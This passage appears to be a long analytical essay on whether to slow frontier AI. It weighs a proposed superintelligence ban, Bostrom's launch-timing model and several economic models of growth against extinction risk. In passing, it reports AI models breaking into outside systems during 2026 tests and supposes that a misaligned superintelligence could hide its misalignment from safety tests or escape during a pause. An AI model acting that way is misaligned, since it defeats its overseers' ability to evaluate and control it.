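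The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would sacrifice the most benefits. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that number. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI.

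New agencies can take years to write rules. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules two and a half years later, in January 2013. If the AI department took as long, and better AI would have made medicine advance 1.7 times as fast, medicine would lose about a year, even if researchers kept every existing model. That would mean about 6.4 million more deaths, again assuming that AI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths. The loss would be smaller if other countries kept developing better AI.

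Researchers may not be able to keep every existing model. The bill as introduced defines superintelligence more narrowly than the sponsors' early summary did. Stan reports that a system must *beat* people in most domains, not just match them, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. But the bill also forbids "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have.

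| Proposal | Do existing models stay in use? | May companies train new ones? | Is research exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Yes | Yes | No exemption needed |
| Amodei's September essay | Yes | Yes, more slowly | No exemption proposed |
| Anthropic's steps since November | Yes | Yes, but no general release for now | The 14-day wait affects only work on AI capabilities |
| Amodei's proposed law | Yes | Yes, if they pass safety tests | The 60–90 day wait affects only work on AI capabilities |
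| Slowdown in *AI 2027* | Yes, except the strongest internal one | Yes, in a form people can monitor | No exemption described |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Doubtful | Not above 10^25 operations until rules exist, and never superintelligence | The sponsors' summary mentions none |

Representative Casar has since suggested a smaller bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that is right, taking AI out of AI research would slow progress to between half and three quarters of its current speed. Each year under such a law would then delay frontier AI by three to six months, and scientists could keep using all existing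 AI.

### Would a rival take the lead?

The most common objection to any of this is that someone else will carry on. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei partly agrees, and one of his reasons for rejecting a pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first.

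The objection becomes more serious as the delay gets longer. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A pause of two and a half years would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or lost access to the chips it needs.

Supporters of slowing have several replies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills on chips and export controls. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the government to seek an international ban, and its sponsors also want export controls. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but that is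 far from an agreement on limits. Nobody yet has a proven way to check whether a country is secretly training a large model.

Competition between American companies creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because they are rarely more than a few months apart. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that would slow everyone at once, and this competition is a good reason to do so. It also makes voluntary steps hard to trust. Casar told Roll Call that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk, and Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

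The objections about rivals and lost cures are in tension. If China would build the same AI a few months later, an American slowdown would delay the cures by only a few months. If nobody else could build it, a slowdown would cause more deaths, but there would be no rival to fear. An opponent of a slowdown can hold both views by arguing that Chinese companies would build the AI and not share the benefits. This argument has some support, since many new drugs are already available only in China. Even so, the loss to rivals and the loss of cures can't both be as large as possible.

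### Would the limits spread to harmless uses?

The other common worry is that a law against superintelligence would restrict ordinary science, and the bill's wording gives some grounds for this. Roll Call lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of biological weapons among the forbidden traits, and a narrow model that designs viruses to treat infections might well have that capacity. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. A cautious university lawyer might tell a laboratory to drop a useful model even if no prosecutor would have brought a case over it.

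Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he told Roll Call he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The limit on training supports him. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

The largest version of Evo 2, one of the biggest biology models, has 40 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training it therefore took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the limit. AlphaFold needed far less. So the pause itself would allow almost all narrow scientific AI to continue.

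That might change as methods improve and developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. If the number falls by a factor of three each year, a limit that blocks that ability has to fall by a factor of nine in two years, to about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. The limit would then cover Evo 2, even though Evo 2 had not become more dangerous. A law could avoid this by limiting only general models and dealing separately with biology models, as Biden's order did. But lawmakers would have to write that distinction into the law and keep it up to date, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention one.

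### How much can existing models still do?

If existing models stay in use, a slowdown does less harm than it seems, because people are still learning to use them. Useful technologies take time to spread, as hybrid corn did, and researchers have had the best current models for only a few months.

In a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, 84% of researchers said they used AI in their work, up from 57% a year earlier, but only 62% used it for research or publishing tasks. Much of this use is help with writing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated from telltale words that AI had helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). Nobody has good figures on how many laboratories use AI every day to plan experiments or analyze data.

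Finished work is also piling up, including software flaws that Project Glasswing found but nobody has fixed yet, and proposed additions to Mathlib that are waiting for reviewers. Better AI would add to both backlogs, while more people to check the results would help immediately.

The bottleneck formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the benefit of existing models is still unused. Suppose these models could make 30% of medical research work three times as fast, but researchers now use them for only 10% of the work. Research then runs at 1/(0.90 + 0.10/3), or about 1.07 times its speed without AI. With full use, it would run at 1/(0.70 + 0.30/3), or 1.25 times that speed. On these assumptions, more than two thirds of the benefit is unused. The 30% and the 10% are guesses, and the true unused share could easily be half or nine tenths.

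The table shows how much medicine would lose from each year without better models. Speeds are relative to research with no AI at all.

| Speed with better AI | Years lost if use stays as it is | Years lost with full use of existing models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1.7 times | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.88 |

If better AI would help medicine only modestly, making full use of existing models would recover about half the loss. If Amodei is right about a tenfold speedup, it would recover almost nothing. The compromise therefore looks good unless one expects AI to find ways around slow clinical trials.

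Adoption also takes effort, so full use would not come on the first day of a pause. Governments could speed it up by paying for training, shared medical data and people to check AI's results, all of which would be worth having even without a pause. A law that took existing models away would return research to its speed without AI, and the yearly loss would rise to 0.29 years in the top row and 0.41 in the middle one.

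## Should people alive today want AI slowed?

A person alive today could die in an AI catastrophe, or could die of old age a few years before AI produces a treatment for it. In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom works out how to balance these risks. He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient, but so may waiting, and the patient has to guess whether a better surgeon will be available next year.

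Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we choose. The difference matters because extinction would prevent all future generations, while a delay mainly hurts people who are already alive. Bostrom wrote in replies to readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible, more complicated ethics.

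### Now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average living person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

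(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

At a 97% risk, people would expect to live 42 more years on average instead of 40, but all 42 would come from a 3% chance of an enormously long life. The break-even risk is much lower if the gain is smaller. If medicine added only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

These averages don't show who gets the treatment. If only half of the world's people got it, average life expectancy after a success would be 720 years and the limit would still be 94%, but the other half would have taken the risk without gaining any life expectancy.

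### How long to wait

People can also launch later, when the risk may be lower. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, and p the risk that a launch kills everyone. Safety research lowers p at a steady rate r.

Someone who waits another year gains r·p in the chance of surviving the launch. They also get a year of ordinary life, which is worth m₁ if we count the whole prize of 1/m₁ years as 1. The cost is a chance m₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the cost:

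r·p + m₁ = m₀·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (r + m₀)

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the threshold p* is about 18.6%. The best wait from a starting risk p₀ is ln(p₀/p*)/r. A starting risk of 20% is just above the threshold, so the best wait is 8 months. For a starting risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years.

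The table shows a selection of Bostrom's results. The 31.4 years corrects a slip in the paper that one of his readers found.

| Risk falls each year by | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
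| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, a long wait is best only if the starting risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. If progress is fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch. If there is almost no progress, waiting achieves little, and launching at once is best even with an 80% chance of killing everyone, because a 20% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 280 years on average. Many people will take that result as a reason to distrust the model, and several of its assumptions deserve a closer look.

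### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic model gives a year of life in the 3400s the same value as next year. Many people care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The now-or-never limit then drops from 97% to about 44%. The discount rate is also added to the denominator of the timing formula, so people wait for a lower risk.

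Some of the resulting waits are so long that almost everyone alive today would die before they ended. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait with 3% discounting is 142 years. At the model's death rate, about 97% of people now alive would be dead by then.

Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, which favors launching sooner. This effect is limited, because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to survive long enough to have it. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, it is never right to launch at a risk above about 34%, however good life afterwards would be.

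Most people would also refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom models this caution by making extra years count for less as life gets longer. In his middle case, a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as good, so the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of winning is at least 60%.

| Assumptions, with risk falling 10% a year | Start at 20% | Start at 50% |
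|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Now | 6.7 years |
| With both of these and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes makes a big difference at this rate of progress. But the figure for risk aversion comes from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans, and applying it to lives of 1,400 years is very speculative. Some people also think a life is more or less complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view, there is much less to gain from longer lives and the young have a lot to lose, so the best wait is much longer. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds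 would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy improvements run out.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about 3.6 months, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two periods together roughly halve the risk. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. The best time to launch is often the end of a period of fast progress, so the same few pause lengths recur.

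This changes the advice about the years before the system exists. In another scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If people could get the system immediately, the best choice would be to take it and then pause for 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20%, or 4.1 years if it is 50%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to a system that is ready and take their time before fully deploying it.

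The burst of progress is plausible and fits Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early to help much, but Bostrom assumed the rates rather than measuring them. His model also assumes that all the danger from the new system comes at launch. But in 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during tests, before their release. If a superintelligence could escape during the pause, rushing to build it before pausing would be more dangerous than Bostrom's model implies.

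Bostrom recommends using safety tests instead of a fixed date to decide when to launch an AI system. In his model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and it fails a test with a probability equal to its risk. A single pass at the start would lower the expected risk from 50% to about 20%, because the dangerous systems would mostly have failed. Testing sometimes lengthens the average wait and sometimes shortens it, but it always makes people better off in the model. This benefit depends on the tests reflecting the system's real risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay on Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may know enough about its situation to hide its misalignment.

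Someone also has to carry out the pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company pausing until a competitor catches up, because such a pause ends by itself. But leads are only a few months long, and the best pause in his models is often longer than a year. A longer pause needs governments, and he lists many ways that could go wrong. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, ending it could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capabilities. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

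### The death rate is too high

The biggest problem with the numbers is the constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The world's actual rate is about 0.76%, less than a third of that.

Bostrom chose an annual death rate of 1/40 because it gives the right average number of remaining years of life. But a model with a constant rate can match either how long people live or how many die next year, not both. Few people now alive will die in the next decade, and many more will die later, as they get old. The model has 22% of them dying within ten years, when the true figure is probably below 10%. It therefore greatly overstates the harm of waiting during the years that matter for the decision.

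None of Bostrom's later models corrects this. Some change the death rate, but only from the moment a system is ready to launch.

At a constant death rate of 0.76%, the threshold drops from 18.6% to (0.0076 − 0.0007)/(0.105 + 0.0076), or about 6%. That is too low, because people alive now will age. A better approximation starts at 0.76% and rises by 3.7% a year, which matches both today's death rate and an average of 40 remaining years. The table shows the best waits if the risk falls by 10% a year.

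| Death rate before launch | Start at 20% | Start at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year (Bostrom) | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 0.76% a year | 11 years | 20 years |
| 0.76% a year at first, then rising | 8 years | 15 years |

With a starting risk of 20%, the correction lengthens the wait from almost nothing to about eight years. The correction matters much less if safety progress is fast. If the risk halves every year, the wait for the same starting risk grows from 2.6 years to at most 4.3.

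The correction can reverse the advice. McAleese guesses that the risk is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. On those guesses, people should launch immediately if the calculation uses Bostrom's death rate, but wait nearly 20 years if it uses the rising one.

The number of years of life gained also matters. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the best wait starting from 20% would be about 11 years, even with Bostrom's own death rate. By contrast, if treatments took ten years to reach patients after the launch, the threshold would fall only from 18.6% to 18.5%, because losing a few years at the start barely reduces a gain of 1,400 years.

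### The old and the young

An average death rate also obscures a conflict of interest between younger and older people. In rich countries, the chance of dying within a year is very roughly 0.2% at age 40, 2% at 70, and 10% at 85, and it doubles about every eight years. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If they consider only their own survival, a 40-year-old should want to wait about 13 years, a 70-year-old about a year and a half, and an 85-year-old not at all.

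Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories recommend, therefore favors launching sooner. But the poor gain only if they get the treatments, and the record of expensive new medicines reaching them isn't encouraging.

People also care about each other. A grandmother may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That conclusion is probably hasty, because parents often accept large sacrifices for their children, and few would want their children to do the same for them.

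Better medicine developed without superintelligence would lower everyone's risk of dying while waiting for superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for superintelligence, because their chance of dying in that time would be about the same as it is over less than ten years at present. One reader objected that Bostrom works out how such a breakthrough would change the best date for superintelligence but never estimates how likely the breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has so far been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

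### Would people accept the gamble?

Unlike a heart patient, who decides for herself, a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for eight billion people. Häggström considers Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a total ban, which even he considers a bit excessive.

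Bostrom had answered a similar complaint from a reader by saying that one can analyze a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. This is a fair defense of the paper, though it doesn't answer Häggström's demand. But the same objection applies to a long delay, which also has victims who haven't been asked for their consent. Requiring a majority for launching but not for waiting assumes that waiting is the neutral option, which Bostrom disputes. There is still a good reason to require a majority only for launching, at least if the delay is short, because a majority can later reverse a delay but not extinction.

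Häggström also thinks Bostrom has misjudged what people want. The model counts quality-adjusted years of life, but people also want other things, such as for humanity to continue. He expects that ordinary people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he opposes a form of it that gives people a small chance of a very long life along with a 95% chance that everyone dies.

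His prediction is a guess, but a poll suggests he is right about the general attitude. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slowing AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025. About 64% thought developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe or never build it, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute didn't mention 1,000-year lives, so we don't know how many people would change their minds if they believed such lives were possible.

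It is less clear that people care strongly about future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Most did not think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone but let humanity recover. More did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Apparently people do care about the future of humanity, but they think first of the people who would die.

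### A 97% risk or 97% of the people

A reader raised another objection based on a footnote, where Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can be taken as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under the model, a launch would therefore also be acceptable if it were *certain* to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, though it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

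Bostrom answered that the now-or-never model shows only the conditions under which a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis. He also thought the lottery differed morally from an AI launch, because deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a technology to progress, and because the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

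Both replies are reasonable, but the reader's example shows how little we can conclude from a rise in life expectancy, and the objection also applies to the later models. In the basic timing model, if the risk starts at 20%, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still 18.6%. By the model's measure, that is as bad as the certain death of 1.5 billion people.

### Counting future generations

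Even slight concern for later generations changes the results greatly. A reader of Bostrom's paper calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 18.6% to about 6%.

The best wait depends on how much value we give to future generations. If all future generations together mattered only as much as the people now alive, with their 1,400-year lives, the best wait in the same example would be about 7 years. If they mattered ten times as much, it would be about 28 years.

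Bostrom himself once put the value far higher. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, he estimated that our part of the universe could support more than 10^23 people at a time if humanity settled it, so every second of delay would prevent about 100 trillion lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny part of the total, while extinction loses everything. If the future lasts a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

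Under the impersonal view, people should still launch eventually, because other catastrophes could end humanity while they wait. Binder (2021) weighed this background risk against the risk from launching in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. The timing formula above covers this case if m₀ is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes and m₁ is zero. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%. If it starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. If the AI risk falls by only 2% a year, the threshold is about 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and worried that selfish people should accept an even larger one.

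### The case against astronomical numbers

Matthew Barnett (2026) argues in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that nobody should base AI policy on such numbers. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so he has a commercial interest in faster AI progress, but his arguments don't depend on that interest.

He first thinks nobody can credibly claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years, when experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30. In other fields, almost nobody would accept terrible losses now for the sake of such a forecast. This is a strong argument against most claims about the distant future. It is weaker against claims about extinction, because the main long-term effect, that there would be no more people, is easy to predict.

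For that case, Barnett also argues that an asteroid that killed everyone might leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that did so would presumably survive, build its own civilization and perhaps settle the galaxy, so the universe would not be empty. The loss would be the lives of the eight billion people alive now. He agrees that this would be an absolute disaster, but he says we should compare it with the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

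This reply depends on the AI's civilization being about as valuable as ours. The AIs might not be conscious, or might want things that nobody should care about. Barnett thinks doubts about machine consciousness rest on a confusion, but nobody knows enough to dismiss them. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that with numbers as large as 10^23, even a tiny difference in value between a human future and an AI future would outweigh everything that happens to people now. Barnett answered that a delay would probably keep humans in control only for a while longer, not permanently. The commenter replied that even a 1% chance of permanent control would keep the stakes astronomical. Another commenter noted that AI could also help someone cause extinction with an engineered disease before machines could survive without us, leaving nothing to replace humanity.

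Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He says nearly a billion people would die because of the longer delay, but at the current death rate the number would be about 620 million, even if AI could prevent every death.

His two examples, 10 points a year and 0.1 points a year, are far above and far below the break-even for people alive today, which is roughly their yearly death rate of 0.76%. Barnett expects a delay to reduce the risk by much less than the break-even rate, because he thinks the risk is very low and extra time would barely lower it. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. That is true, but people could learn from a plane crash because almost everyone in the world was still alive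 after it. He also wrote in January 2026 that current models seemed genuinely ethical in the vast majority of their conversations. But the break-ins that came to light later that year happened while models were working on long tasks by themselves, and their behavior in conversations is weak evidence of how they behave on such tasks.

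## How fast should a useful but dangerous technology advance?

Bostrom and Barnett count most of AI's benefits in years of life. Economists usually start with income instead and ask how large a risk of extinction a big rise in living standards could justify. Their answers depend heavily on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who are already rich.

### What is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate. Each year of use also carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. People can stop whenever they like, so the question is how long to run it. He values a year of life at consumption c as:

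u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ = 1, the second term becomes log c. Death counts as zero, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so a year of life can never be worth more than ū, however rich people become.

Let g be the growth rate and δ the yearly risk. Another year of AI brings extra consumption worth g·c·u′(c), and costs a chance δ of losing u(c). It is worthwhile as long as:

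v(c) = u(c) / (c·u′(c)) < g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, people should run the AI until v rises from 6 to 10.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ. Let c be consumption relative to today's. If γ = 1, then v = 6 + log c, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way. If γ = 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today, so people should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If γ = 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% risk. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain from another year of growth, and a higher γ makes this happen sooner.

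Jones made up the 1% for illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 2% a year, g/δ is only 5, which is below the average American's v of 6, so that person should never switch the AI on. Poorer people might disagree. With γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would still want to switch it on.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones lets AI improve health as well. People choose once whether to launch, and the whole risk comes at the launch. If it goes well, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2 and his other assumptions, total welfare is:

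U = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

Here m is the yearly death rate, and 0.01 is the discount rate on the future. Without AI, m is 1% and U is 350 − 25 = 325. With faster growth alone, U rises to 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The launch is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate to 0.5%, U rises to about 458 and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

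| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth barely changes the answer when γ is 2 or 3, because people soon get close to the maximum of ū. Longer life has no such ceiling. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive. By the same formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% even with no extra growth. The case against slowing AI is therefore much stronger when it is based on cures than on wealth.

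The 29% depends on some generous assumptions. Jones assumes that AI would cut the death rate to 0.5%, which means a life expectancy of 200 years, and that without AI the rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would reach 0.5% anyway, 30 years later, the acceptable risk falls to about 15%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people would see the risk to everyone as worse, which would lower all these limits.

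Giving much more weight to the future, by using a lower discount rate, reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does. These figures assume infinite consumption and γ = 2. The acceptable risk rises partly because births continue at the same rate, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%. Both the 91% and 50% limits assume that AI is the only way to lengthen life. If a later generation could launch the same AI more safely, someone who cares about the distant future would rather wait.

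### When the danger grows with the economy

In the central case of Growiec and Prettner (2026), *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, people discount the future by 3% a year, and γ is 1.5. A planner acting for everyone would then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that builds up as an AI-run economy grows, for example through pollution or new weapons. If the yearly hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI, because extinction is eventually certain, faster growth brings it closer, and the extra consumption is soon worth very little.

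The AI in this scenario does nothing to reduce the danger it causes, unlike Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, who spends more on safety as people get richer.

Growiec and Prettner's limits are also far stricter than Jones's, and much of the difference comes from the scale on which they measure consumption. In their formula, life is worth nothing when consumption, C, is 1. For γ = 1.5, the highest acceptable one-off risk works out as:

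1 − (1/0.03 − 1/(0.03875·√C)) / (1/0.03 − 1/(0.18·√C))

This gives their 0.28% only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is worth nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. Matching Jones's value requires C to be 16, which raises the acceptable risk to about 16%. Instead of never accepting a growing danger, the planner would then accept one that started at about 0.14% a year and rose by about 0.015 percentage points each year. That limit is still strict, so faster growth is still much less worthwhile if danger grows with output.

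### Learning by waiting

These models ask whether to use AI, and mostly ignore the option of using it slowly. (Jones mentions that waiting for the risk to fall may be best. One extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, lets people pause, and after its author corrected a coding error in August 2025, a pause turned out to be best in some cases.)

One reason to go slowly is to find out how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. In the model, the new technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, which would become clear after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it by then would be unable to switch back and would suffer damage worth one to five times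 their output.

As long as nothing goes wrong, people become more confident. After t years without a disaster, the chance that there is one to come is:

μ(t) = 0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

This falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch once its yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped, so the sectors with the least potential for harm go first. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years.

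If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take *longer*, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to how powerful the technology is, so a technology that improves faster could do more harm later. It would also make the future so rich that a few years' delay would sacrifice relatively little. But when the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

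Companies in the model adopt too early because they ignore part of the harm to others. As one remedy, Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while letting companies in other sectors choose freely. This resembles the compromise of keeping AI in weather forecasting and medicine while slowing its most dangerous uses.

All of this holds only if people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology, and if the harm is partly irreversible. If every sector could switch back at once, there would be much less reason to wait.

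### Learning by use

Joshua Gans disputes the first of those assumptions. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes his argument that effects on jobs, education and misinformation are hard to assess in a laboratory. In Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, harm comes to light only through use, and wider use is more likely to reveal it.

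His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period, and there is a probability μ that it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The second period counts for a fraction β of the first. If people can stop using AI once they see damage, full use in the first period is worthwhile when:

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b > 0, so μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

(The manuscript has a minus sign in the last denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign.) If b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, AI would be worth using without learning only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Learning raises that limit to 39%. People accept an expected loss at first because they will either discover the harm and stop, or keep using a technology they know is safe.

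If people can't stop using the technology once they start, the same numbers imply more caution. Full use at once is best only when the chance of harm is below 15%. Between 15% and about 29%, people should start with partial use, and above that they shouldn't start. So even when adoption is irreversible, it can be right to try a technology that looks slightly worse than useless, as long as people use only a little of it.

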